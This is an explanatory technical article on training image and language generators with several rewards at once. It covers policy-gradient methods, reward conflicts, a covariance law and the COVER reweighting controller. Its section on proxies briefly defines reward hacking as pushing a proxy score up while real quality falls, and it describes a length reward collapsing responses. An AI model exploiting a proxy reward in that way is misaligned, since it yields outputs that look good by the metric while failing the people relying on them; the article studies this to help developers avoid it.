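# Training a generative model on several reward signals at once: conflicts between rewards, separate value heads and over-optimisation

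## How a generative model is trained on a reward

Text-to-image models turn a written prompt into a picture, and language models turn a prompt into more text. Developers first train these models to imitate huge collections of captioned images or writing. But an output can resemble this data and still not be what the user asked for, such as a picture with the wrong number of giraffes or a misspelled shop sign. So developers usually add a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the *reward*.

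Developers often use more than one reward. For example, they may train an image generator on prompt match, predicted human preference and legible text at once. These rewards partly conflict, each tends to rise more slowly than it would alone, and any of them can rise while the images get worse. These problems all arise in one training loop, which is easier to follow with a single reward first.

### Generation as a chain of decisions

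A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. It starts from pure random noise, $x_T$. A neural network works out a slightly cleaner version, then a cleaner version of that, and after a few dozen steps the result is a finished picture, $x_0$. (Most current models do this on a compressed form of the picture, the *latent*, and decode it at the end.)

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats this process as a series of decisions. The state at step $t$ consists of the prompt $c$, the step number and the current noisy image $x_t$. The action is the next, cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The *policy*, the rule that picks actions, is the model itself, written $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the scorer gives the finished image a single score, $r(x_0,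 c)$.

The model is trained step by step because the learning algorithm needs the probability of the model's output under the model. This is impractical to compute for a whole picture, since it would require summing over every sequence of noisy images that could have led to it. For a single step, the network gives a mean and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of known size, so the probability of the next image follows from the Gaussian formula. As *VGGRPO* (2026), a paper on video generation, points out, the reward can then be any black box, because training doesn't require differentiating through it. Black and colleagues used JPEG file size as one of their first rewards. They also compared their method with an older one that treats the whole picture as a single decision and retrains the model on its own outputs, weighted by reward. The step-by-step method reached higher rewards for small file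 size, large file size and predicted beauty.

Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use *flow matching*, which normally follows a deterministic path from noise to picture. The starting noise fully determines the result, so the model has no alternative steps to try and learn from. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add fresh noise at each step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of noisy images the same. Too little added noise slows learning, and too much ruins the images and so lowers the reward. In their experiments, using 10 steps per picture during training, instead of the 40 used afterwards, made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

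Text generation has the same structure but is simpler. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, the action is the next token, and the network outputs an explicit probability for every possible next token. A response of 2,000 tokens is a chain of 2,000 decisions with a single numerical reward at the end.

### From a reward to an update

The policy-gradient idea fits in one formula. If $J$ is the average reward of the model's outputs, then

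$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the change in the weights that makes a step more likely. The formula multiplies it by the reward and averages over many pictures, so the update favours steps that lead to high-reward pictures over steps that lead to low-reward ones.

This is very noisy when used with raw rewards. Suppose every picture scores between 20 and 24. Then every step of every picture gets a large push towards being more likely, including the steps of the worst picture, and the model learns only from the small differences between these pushes. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline from the reward. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) restates the classical result that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if it does not depend on the finished picture,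 and that it can greatly reduce the gradient's variance. The reward minus the baseline is called the *advantage*. It measures how much better an output did than expected. If the advantage is negative, training makes the steps that produced the output less likely.

The two training methods that dominate this literature differ mostly in where they get the baseline.

**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) usually gets it from a *critic*, also called a value function. This is a second network that looks at an unfinished output and predicts the final reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, build theirs from a copy of the diffusion model, so that it can read noisy latents directly, and train it to minimise the squared gap between its prediction and the reward that the picture went on to receive. Because the reward arrives only at the end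 and they do not discount it, their advantage (before they rescale it across the batch) comes down to

$$A_t = r(x_0,c) - V(x_t,t,c),$$

where $V$ is the critic's prediction. Take a picture that ends with a reward of 0.75. If the critic predicted 0.60 from the initial noise and 0.90 halfway through, the first step has an advantage of +0.15 and the halfway step one of −0.15. The update makes the first step more likely and the halfway step less likely, even though both belong to the same picture. That is the attraction of a critic, provided its predictions are any good. With several rewards there is also a design choice to make, between one output (a *value head*) for all of them and a separate one for each.

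**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) has no critic. It generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here is one group of made-up pictures for a prompt for four giraffes. The reward is the counting reward from *Flow-GRPO*, which is 1 minus the relative error in the number of objects.

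| Picture | Giraffes | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.75) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.63 |

The standard deviation is 0.306. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing it, which would give 0.71, 0.71, 0 and −1.41. Nothing hangs on this except the ability to reproduce a paper's numbers.)

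Every denoising step of picture 4 gets the same advantage, −1.63, whether or not that step contributed to the missing giraffes. The division also removes information about how far apart the rewards were. A group with rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.70 has the same four advantages, though its worst picture is much better. If all four pictures score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

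GRPO uses less memory because it doesn't need a second large network, which is why *Flow-GRPO* uses it. PPO with a critic needs only one picture per prompt, so Liang and colleagues could cover more prompts with the same number of pictures.

Both methods limit how far the model moves. They typically make several updates from one batch of outputs, and after the first update the model is no longer quite the one that produced the batch. So they track the ratio $\rho_t$ between a step's probability under the current model and its probability under the old one, and maximise

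$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

Once the probability of a good step has risen by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, raising it further does not increase the training objective. For images, $\varepsilon$ can be tiny. Liang and colleagues set it to 0.00001 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.0001 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Clipping limits how far the model moves only relative to the last batch, so small updates can still add up to a large change. Many training runs therefore include a *KL penalty*, which lowers the objective as the model moves away from the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. *AdaGRPO* (2026) gives what is now the usual form for flow-matching models, the clipped objective minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the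 current policy and a frozen reference copy. For Gaussian denoising steps, the divergence is easy to compute because it reduces to the squared distance between the two networks' predictions, scaled by a factor that depends on the noise level. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. Researchers disagree about how much this protects image quality.

Some methods do not use step probabilities. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates a group of pictures, turns each reward into a number between 0 and 1 according to how it compares with the group's average, and then uses the ordinary denoising loss to move the model towards the better pictures and away from the worse ones. It needs only the finished pictures, not the denoising steps that led to them. Like GRPO, it compares rewards within a group, so most questions about combining rewards apply to it too.

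### The rewards

Some rewards are learned models that imitate human judgments or compare a picture with a text, and others are programmed checks. The image ranges below are roughly those that Zheng and colleagues report across base and fine-tuned models. The language-model rewards appear in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models to call external software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code.

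| Reward | What it measures | How it works | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between picture and prompt | The CLIP network encodes both as vectors; the score is the cosine similarity | 0.24–0.30 |
| HPSv2.1 | Human preference | A network trained on large-scale human annotations | 0.20–0.33 |
| PickScore | Human preference | A CLIP-based network trained on people's choices between two pictures for one prompt | 20–24 |
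| GenEval | Right objects, number, colours and positions | An object detector plus rules | 0–1 |
| OCR | Legible, correct text in the picture | Text-recognition software compares what it reads with the requested words | 0–1 |
| Correctness | Right answer, or right tool call | Comparison with a known answer | −3 to 3 for tool calls; often 0 or 1 elsewhere |
| Format | Required structure of the response | A rule | 0 or 1 |
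| Length | Response within a length limit | A token count | Depends on the rule; 0 or 1 for a simple limit |

The learned scores vary within narrow ranges. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at its worst and the best fine-tuned version differ by about 0.06 on CLIPScore, so a change of 0.01 matters there but would barely matter on GenEval.

Rewards with the same name can also be calculated differently. Liang and colleagues give a GenEval reward of 1 if a picture passes every check and 0 otherwise. *Flow-GRPO* gives partial credit, so a picture with three of the four requested giraffes scores 0.75. For text, *Flow-GRPO* counts the edits needed to turn the rendered string into the requested one, divides by the length of the requested string and subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum score of zero. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN scores 0.75. Liang and colleagues use the fraction of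 requested characters that the text-recognition software recognises. By that description, a sign reading OPEN OPEN would get full marks, whereas it scores zero under the edit-distance rule. Their PickScore values are also on a different scale, rising from about −1.4 for the untrained model to about 0.2 after training, so they should not be compared directly with the usual values of 20 to 24.

Even the score before reward training depends on the sampling method. Zheng and colleagues measure 0.24 on GenEval for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with plain sampling and 0.63 for the same model with *classifier-free guidance*, which runs the network with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two outputs.

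Experiments use a few other scores mainly as *held-out metrics*, meaning that the model being evaluated was not trained on them. The LAION aesthetics predictor is a linear model on top of CLIP, trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. Its scores typically fall between 5 and 6.5. ImageReward (about −0.6 to 1.5) and UnifiedReward (about 2 to 3.5) are learned models that score overall quality and preference.

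### Several rewards at once

Each reward in the table is an imperfect measure of quality. An object detector can confirm that an image contains four giraffes but cannot detect ugly lighting, and a preference model may give a high score to a handsome poster with a misspelled title. Zheng and colleagues ran GRPO on one reward at a time, and their results show that one score can be a poor guide to another. Training on GenEval alone raised the model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.97, but its OCR score only from 0.12 to 0.30. Training on PickScore alone gave an excellent PickScore of 23.62 but a GenEval score of 0.54, below the original model's score with guidance.

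Each reward is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something people want. *Over-optimisation*, or reward hacking, means continuing to raise a proxy's score after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

Developers use several rewards mainly because each measures a part of quality that the others miss. They also hope that a shortcut which raises one score will lower another.

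The simplest way to combine rewards is a *weighted sum*, or scalarisation,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_M r_M,$$

after which training proceeds as if $R$ were the only reward. Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, call this "early scalarization", because the developer settles the trade-off before training begins. Their example is image editing. One reward measures how well the model follows an instruction such as "turn this woman into a warrior", and another measures how much of the source photograph survives. More aggressive editing raises the instruction score and tends to lower the preservation score.

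Imagine five fine-tuned editing models with these average scores:

| Model | Instruction | Preservation | Sum, weights 0.8 / 0.2 | Sum, weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.78** | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.65 | **0.80** |
| E | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

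Model B scores higher than model E on both rewards, so there is no reason to choose E. B *dominates* E, meaning it is at least as good on every reward and strictly better on at least one. None of the models dominates A, B, C or D, so these four make up the *Pareto front* of this collection. Switching from one of them to another always gives up some of one reward to get more of the other. Which of the four is best depends on what the user wants, and the weights are a way to specify that in advance.

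A weighted sum is an imperfect way to combine the rewards. Changing the weights moves the top score from A to B to D, but no pair of weights puts C first. C lies just below the straight line between B and D, so B or D always has a higher weighted sum. A developer who wants something like C, with slightly more preservation than B and much more editing than D, has to combine the rewards in some other way.

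## When raising one reward lowers another

Training a model on several rewards often lowers one of them, even when every reward has a positive weight. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this *cross-objective interference*. They studied it in language models and derived a short formula for when it should happen.

### The covariance law

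Take one prompt, and an idealised model that can set the probability of each possible output separately. Let $p(y)$ be the current probability of output $y$ and $s(y)$ its combined score. A sensible update looks for a new distribution $q$ with a high average score that stays close to the old one:

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{q}[s] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The solution is

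$$p^+(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\eta s(y')}}.$$

The update multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. (Game theorists know the same rule as the discrete-time replicator dynamic, which *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects to policy-gradient training.)

For a small step, $e^{\eta s} \approx 1 + \eta s$, and the formula simplifies to

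$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big],$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score and $s(y) - \bar s$ is the output's advantage. The new average of any single reward $r_m$ is then

$$\sum_y p^+(y)\,r_m(y) \approx \bar r_m + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r_m s] - \bar r_m \bar s\big) = \bar r_m + \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s).$$

Under the covariance law, a small update changes a reward by the step size times the reward's covariance with the combined score, measured over the model's own outputs. With many prompts, this covariance is computed within each prompt and then averaged.

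If the score is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j).$$

The first part is the contribution from training on the reward itself, which is never negative but can be very small. For a pass/fail reward that a fraction $f$ of outputs pass, the variance is $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 when half of them pass and only about 0.02 when 2% do. Whether a rarely earned reward rises or falls therefore depends mostly on how it varies with the others.

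### A worked example

Suppose a language model answers one mathematics problem in four ways, and training rewards it for accuracy (hard) and conciseness (easy).

| Answer | Probability | Accuracy | Conciseness | Score, weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Score, weights 0.25 / 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Short, correct | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long, wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
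| Short, wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Average accuracy is 0.4 and average conciseness is 0.6. Each reward has a variance of 0.24. Only 10% of the answers earn both, so the covariance between the two rewards is $0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = -0.14$.

With equal weights, the covariance of accuracy with the score is $0.5 \times 0.24 - 0.5 \times 0.14 = +0.05$. With a weight of 0.25 on accuracy and 0.75 on the other reward, it is $0.25 \times 0.24 - 0.75 \times 0.14 = -0.045$. For a step size of 0.1, the law therefore gives a new accuracy of 0.405 with equal weights and 0.3955 with unequal weights. The exact exponential formula gives the same numbers to four decimal places. Accuracy falls at any positive accuracy weight below about 0.37, even though the model already gives some answers that are both short and correct.

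The equal-weight column has a quieter problem. The average score is 0.5, so the long correct answers and the short wrong ones both have an advantage of exactly zero. Four fifths of the model's answers contribute nothing to the update, because what each gains on one reward it loses on the other. *GD²PO* (2026) describes this cancellation and points out that normalising each reward separately before adding them does not prevent it. (It doesn't here either: the two normalised advantages still add up to zero.)

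Lu and Jiang's own example is simpler. A model produces only two outputs, one good and one bad as judged by reward $m$, but the combined score is higher for the bad one. If $p$ is the probability of the bad output, the covariance is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})\,(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}}),$$

which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 1. Each update adds $\eta(s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{good}})$ to the log-odds of the bad output. Say it starts at 10% and the log-odds rise by 0.5 per update. After five updates the bad output has a probability of 58%, and after ten, 94%. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the decline slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end, so a developer who looks only at the start of a run might miss it.

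### Why the sign can change

The covariance keeps its sign if there are only two outputs and their scores are fixed. With more outputs, the sign may change because the average score changes with the probabilities.

When the four-answer model continues training with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, using the exact formula and a step size of 1, accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.35 in two updates as the short wrong answers become more likely and the long correct ones less likely. It then recovers to 0.43 after five updates and 0.71 after ten, because the short correct answers have the highest score and eventually become the most likely.

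A weaker model might start by giving long wrong answers 80% of the time, long correct ones 15% and short wrong ones 5%, with no short correct ones. At these weights a long correct answer scores 0.25, above the initial average of 0.075, so accuracy rises at first. But short wrong answers score 0.75 and grow faster. Once they raise the average above 0.25, long correct answers score below it and lose probability. Accuracy rises from 15% to 20% in three updates, then falls to 2% after ten. The update can only reweight answers the model already gives, so the model never learns to give short correct ones.

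In both cases the rewards and their weights stay the same throughout training. Testing whether two rewards conflict at one stage can therefore give the wrong answer for another stage.

All this assumes the idealised update. In practice, PPO and GRPO also use clipping. Lu and Jiang prove that if clipping removes little enough of the gradient, a reward that would have improved without clipping still does not fall. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the standard deviation by which GRPO divides a summed reward depends on the covariance between every pair of rewards. These covariances therefore also affect the size of the update.

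### Nine ways to combine three objectives

To find out how common interference is, Lu and Jiang trained language models with nine established methods.

| Method | How it combines the objectives |
|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum with fixed, equal weights |
| Lagrangian | Treats one reward as the main one and raises the weight of any other that is below its target |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | Moves weight towards rewards that are far below the best value seen so far |
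| Dynamic | Moves weight towards rewards with large gradients that also help the others |
| PAMA | Chooses weights by solving a minimum-norm problem on the rewards |
| MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL, FAMO | Work from each objective's own gradient or loss |

Their main test used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and they kept a fifth of the problems for evaluation. The rewards came from three pass/fail rules. *Accuracy* is 1 if the final boxed answer matches the reference. *Clarity* is 1 if the response contains a boxed answer and has visible steps, such as two numbered items or two words like "first" and "then". *Conciseness* is 1 if the response is shorter than the average response generated so far in training.

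Under the conciseness rule, shorter responses lower the average length, so the next response has to be shorter still to earn the reward. Nothing in the rule stops this decline. In a run that used this reward alone, responses shrank to about two tokens and accuracy fell to zero.

Most runs used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, without clipping. Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one reward fell from its peak by more than both the noise level and 15% of its range, while another reward improved after that peak. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small model without instruction training, eight of the nine methods showed interference and the ninth, PAMA, failed to learn. On the instruction-tuned version, all nine showed interference, though PAMA only barely. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained in the same way, seven methods improved all three rewards, the plain weighted sum showed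 interference, and PAMA again failed to learn. In every run with interference, accuracy was the reward that fell.

The same split appeared in larger models, which Lu and Jiang trained with either the plain weighted sum or Dynamic, on MATH-500 or on algebra problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.67 at its peak, 0.51 at the end | Lost accuracy |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.50 at the start, 0.38 at the end | Lost accuracy |
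| Ministral-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 at the start, 0.51 at the end | Lost accuracy |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 0.23 at the start, 0.19 at the end | Small loss |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.31 to 0.80 on one problem set, 0.49 to 0.95 on the other | Improved on everything |

In the four models that lost accuracy, clarity rose to at least 0.92 and responses shrank to about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B's responses shrank too, but levelled off at about 650 tokens.

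The losses extended beyond mathematics. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. On XSum, a news summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, but their "faithfulness" score, the share of their words that match the reference, rose.

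Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone. It finished at 0.535, down 0.059 from its peak. When trained on a plain weighted sum of all three rewards, it finished at 0.359, down 0.141 from its peak. Instability accounts for some of the loss, but most of it comes from the other two rewards.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Dynamic method in an earlier paper, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, using the same three objectives. Their results also support the idea that the conflict depends on the model. Qwen3-8B could improve on all three objectives, while Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B consistently lost accuracy as their responses got shorter. Conciseness improved quickly during training and accuracy slowly, so the Dynamic method cut the weight on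 conciseness from a third to about a fifth and gave most of the difference to accuracy.

### How well covariance predicts the losses

The law fits some results. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, one reward was a crude measure of helpfulness that counted words up to 150. Its covariance with the combined score was negative on 42% of the training prompts, far more than for any other reward. This word-count reward ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction following gained 0.19. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the covariance of accuracy with the combined score averaged 0.057 while accuracy was climbing and 0.009 after it levelled off.

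The failures are more serious because they include the main result. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36, even though it had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of the prompts. The MBPP pass rate and XSum coverage also fell, although their average covariances were positive. The opposite error occurred on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 despite a very slightly negative average covariance.

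Lu and Jiang's explanation, that the law covers only a single update, must be incomplete, because if every small update has a positive covariance, each should raise accuracy a little and accuracy should rise overall. The averages cover whole runs and could hide a late period of negative covariance, which may be what happened with helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF. That is less likely to explain accuracy on MATH-500, where a running average of a closely related covariance usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16. The real updates must differ from the idealised one in some way that matters. Real steps have a finite size, the gradient estimates are noisy, all outputs share one set of weights, and the covariance was measured on training problems but accuracy on test problems.

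### COVER: raising a weight when the covariance is low

Lu and Jiang turned the law into a controller called COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting). It starts from a plain weighted sum. After each batch it works as follows:

1. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between each reward and the weight that the responses received in the clipped update (roughly, their advantage).
2. It averages this over the prompts and adds the result to a running average.
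3. If the running average for a reward is below that reward's target, it multiplies the reward's weight by $e^{0.05\,\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the shortfall. Otherwise it leaves the weight alone.

For example, a shortfall of 0.30 raises the weight by about 1.5% in one step. Weights never decrease, although a weight's share of the total can. The method doesn't need a separate gradient for each reward, so it adds almost no computation to training.

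In the main result, averaged over three runs on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER cut the drop in accuracy from 0.149 with the plain weighted sum to 0.101, and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. This required a covariance target of 0.40, far above the usual range. The covariance for accuracy never reached that target, so the controller raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until it made up 74% of the total. With a target of 0.15, inside the usual range, the drop was 0.165, no better than with the plain weighted sum. The gain therefore came from steadily moving weight to accuracy, and the covariance affected only how fast the weight moved.

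There is some evidence that the timing of the weights matters as well as their size. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang fixed the weights at the averages that COVER had used, and instruction following was 0.676, compared with 0.714 under COVER. But helpfulness was higher with the fixed weights (0.764 against 0.729), so COVER made a different trade-off and was not clearly better. They did not run this comparison on MATH-500, where a fixed accuracy weight of 74% would have been the obvious baseline.

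Results elsewhere were mixed:

| Task | Reward at risk | Final value, weighted sum | Final value, COVER | Side effect of COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 1.5B model | Accuracy | 0.358 | 0.435 | Conciseness 0.959 to 0.859 |
| MATH-500, 7B model, target 0.10 | Accuracy | 0.299 | 0.449 | Not reported |
| MBPP | Pass rate | 0.424 | 0.475 | Conciseness 0.864 to 0.720 |
| GSM8K | Accuracy | 0.848 | 0.830 | Conciseness 0.884 to 0.932 |
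| XSum | Coverage | 0.054 | 0.053 | Faithfulness 0.794 to 0.737 |

On MBPP, COVER reduced the drop in pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but the model still ended below the 0.565 it had before training. On XSum, coverage lost almost half its value within ten steps, before the controller had moved the weights much. At 7B, higher targets did not reliably prevent accuracy from collapsing. When Lu and Jiang switched from REINFORCE to GRPO, which is closer to what most developers use, COVER only matched the plain weighted sum on every model they tried. They acknowledge that COVER protects one reward at the expense of conciseness and does not improve everything at once.

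### Parts of a prompt that compete in images

Lu and Jiang tested only language models. *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (Wi, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a close parallel in image generators. It scores each part of a prompt separately, checking the presence, colour, number and position of objects. In one example, a prompt asks for a spider, three hammers and something grey, and the images that get the grey right often leave out the spider or the hammers.

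One study generated ten images for each prompt and measured which parts of the prompt tended to succeed together. In the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of pairs of parts that were negatively correlated rose sharply as prompts became more complex, and reward training with Flow-GRPO did not prevent this. The study also reports that models with more negative correlations get fewer prompts entirely right, but it compared only three models.

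Their remedy weights each part by its correlations with the other parts, whereas COVER uses each reward's covariance with the total. If $\alpha_k$ is the average correlation of part $k$ with the other parts, its weight is proportional to $e^{1-\alpha_k}$. A part with an average correlation of −0.2 gets about 1.8 times the weight of one with +0.4. Adding this weighting to an otherwise identical training set-up raised the share of prompts with every part correct from 0.353 to 0.391, and the share of individual parts correct from 0.799 to 0.813. Both gains are modest, and better training prompts had already contributed more, but the share of fully correct images rose more than the share of correct parts, as one would hope from a method aimed at parts that crowd each other out. Wi and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would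 replicate.

### Why some models are spared

The covariance law does not explain why Qwen3 models improved on everything while Qwen2.5 models, trained the same way, did not. Lu and Jiang propose a second cause: slow progress near mediocre solutions. A model that gives short, neat, wrong answers already earns two of the three rewards. If the gradient is weak there, training may stall.

Their argument uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

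$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla V\|^2 \ \ge\ \mu\,(V^* - V),$$

where $V$ is the average combined score and $V^*$ the best achievable. If $\mu$ is positive, the gradient can vanish only at the best solution, and the larger $\mu$ is, the stronger the gradient must be everywhere else. They derive

$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\gamma - 2B\sigma_{\max}\right), \qquad \gamma \approx \varepsilon\,\sigma_{\min}\sqrt{cL}.$$

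$p^*$ is the probability that the model gives the best response, $s^*$ is that response's score, $L$ is its length in tokens, and $B$ is the largest possible score. The constants $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ describe how strongly and how weakly the network's outputs can react to a change in its weights, $c$ measures how closely the gradients from different tokens align, and every token's probability must be at least $\varepsilon$ below 1. On this account, a model avoids interference if it already gives the best response fairly often and its token gradients reinforce one another.

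This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Lu and Jiang did not measure $\mu$ for any model because the terms require too much computation. They tried a training method based on the idea, which forced the token gradients into better agreement, but it brought no gain.

Another problem is that the formula makes $\mu$ negative for every model that meets the theorem's assumptions. If every token's probability is at most $1-\varepsilon$, then $p^*$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^L$, and $p^*/(1-p^*)$ is at most $1/(\varepsilon L)$. The first term in the brackets is then at most $B\sigma_{\min}\sqrt{c/L}$, which is always smaller than $2B\sigma_{\max}$, so $\mu$ is negative. The condition therefore holds trivially, since its left side can't be negative and its right side can't be positive, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that training will avoid stalling.

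The results depend on the model. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters improved on every objective and Llama with 8 billion did not. Lu and colleagues suspect that pretraining either left some models no room to improve or didn't give them the capacity to learn certain objectives, but they did not test this.

### Three different things called conflict

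Papers on this subject use "conflict" for at least three situations, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some rewards cannot all be maximised at once. For example, no model can score highly both on a reward for small image files and on a reward for large ones. This conflict comes from the rewards and the task, so no training method can remove it. A developer can only choose a point on the Pareto front or keep several models for different preferences. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) takes the second approach, using a small set of policies and a rule for choosing among them. It also defines coefficients for how strongly objectives conflict, and uses them to bound how much that conflict can impair learning.

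Rewards can appear to conflict in this way when they don't. Coverage and faithfulness on XSum trade off in practice, but a summary identical to the reference would get full marks on both. On IFEval, a reward for longer responses and a reward for shorter ones reached 1.00 and 0.96 together under MGDA, presumably because responses could pass 150 words and still be shorter than the average from earlier in training. But instruction following suffered, finishing at 0.54, compared with 0.69 under a plain weighted sum.

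Two rewards can **conflict on the model's current outputs**, and a negative covariance between them measures this. In the four-answer example, accuracy and conciseness conflict even though one answer satisfies both. Such a conflict can disappear as the model changes, and different weights or a wider range of outputs may help.

Two rewards' gradients can conflict because the same network parameters are used for every output. An update that improves the lettering on shop signs also changes weights that the network uses for portraits, and may make the portraits worse. This can happen even if no single output affects both rewards, so covariances within a prompt would not reveal it. The usual test is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative if they point partly against each other. There may still be a direction that improves both rewards. *Reward-free Alignment for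 Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weighted loss can miss this direction. Methods that combine gradients, such as minimum-norm updates, try to find it.

Lu and Jiang measured these cosines on three models during training. They were mostly zero or positive and drifted towards zero, which rules out a persistent gradient conflict as the cause of the lost accuracy. This also makes the drop harder to explain. If no two gradients oppose each other, a small step along their weighted sum should not lower any of the rewards, and the positive covariances also suggest this. Both measures describe small, exact steps on the training problems. The more likely causes are therefore the size of the real steps, the noise in them, and the gap between training and test problems. No experiment has yet separated these causes.

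## Why each score rises more slowly in joint training

A reward can rise in joint training and still finish lower than it would have if the model had been trained on it alone. Liang and colleagues give one of the few direct comparisons. They trained two image generators for 300 iterations on one reward at a time, and then on CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together with equal weights. The last column divides the joint-training gain by the single-reward gain.

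| Model | Reward | Untrained | Trained alone | Trained jointly | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIPScore | 0.2250 | 0.3431 | 0.2896 | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | 0.1727 | 0.3912 | 0.3441 | 78% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GenEval | 0.1558 | 0.6392 | 0.4986 | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIPScore | 0.2275 | 0.3029 | 0.2772 | 66% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv2.1 | 0.1750 | 0.3642 | 0.3130 | 73% |
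| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.2013 | 0.9758 | 0.9241 | 93% |

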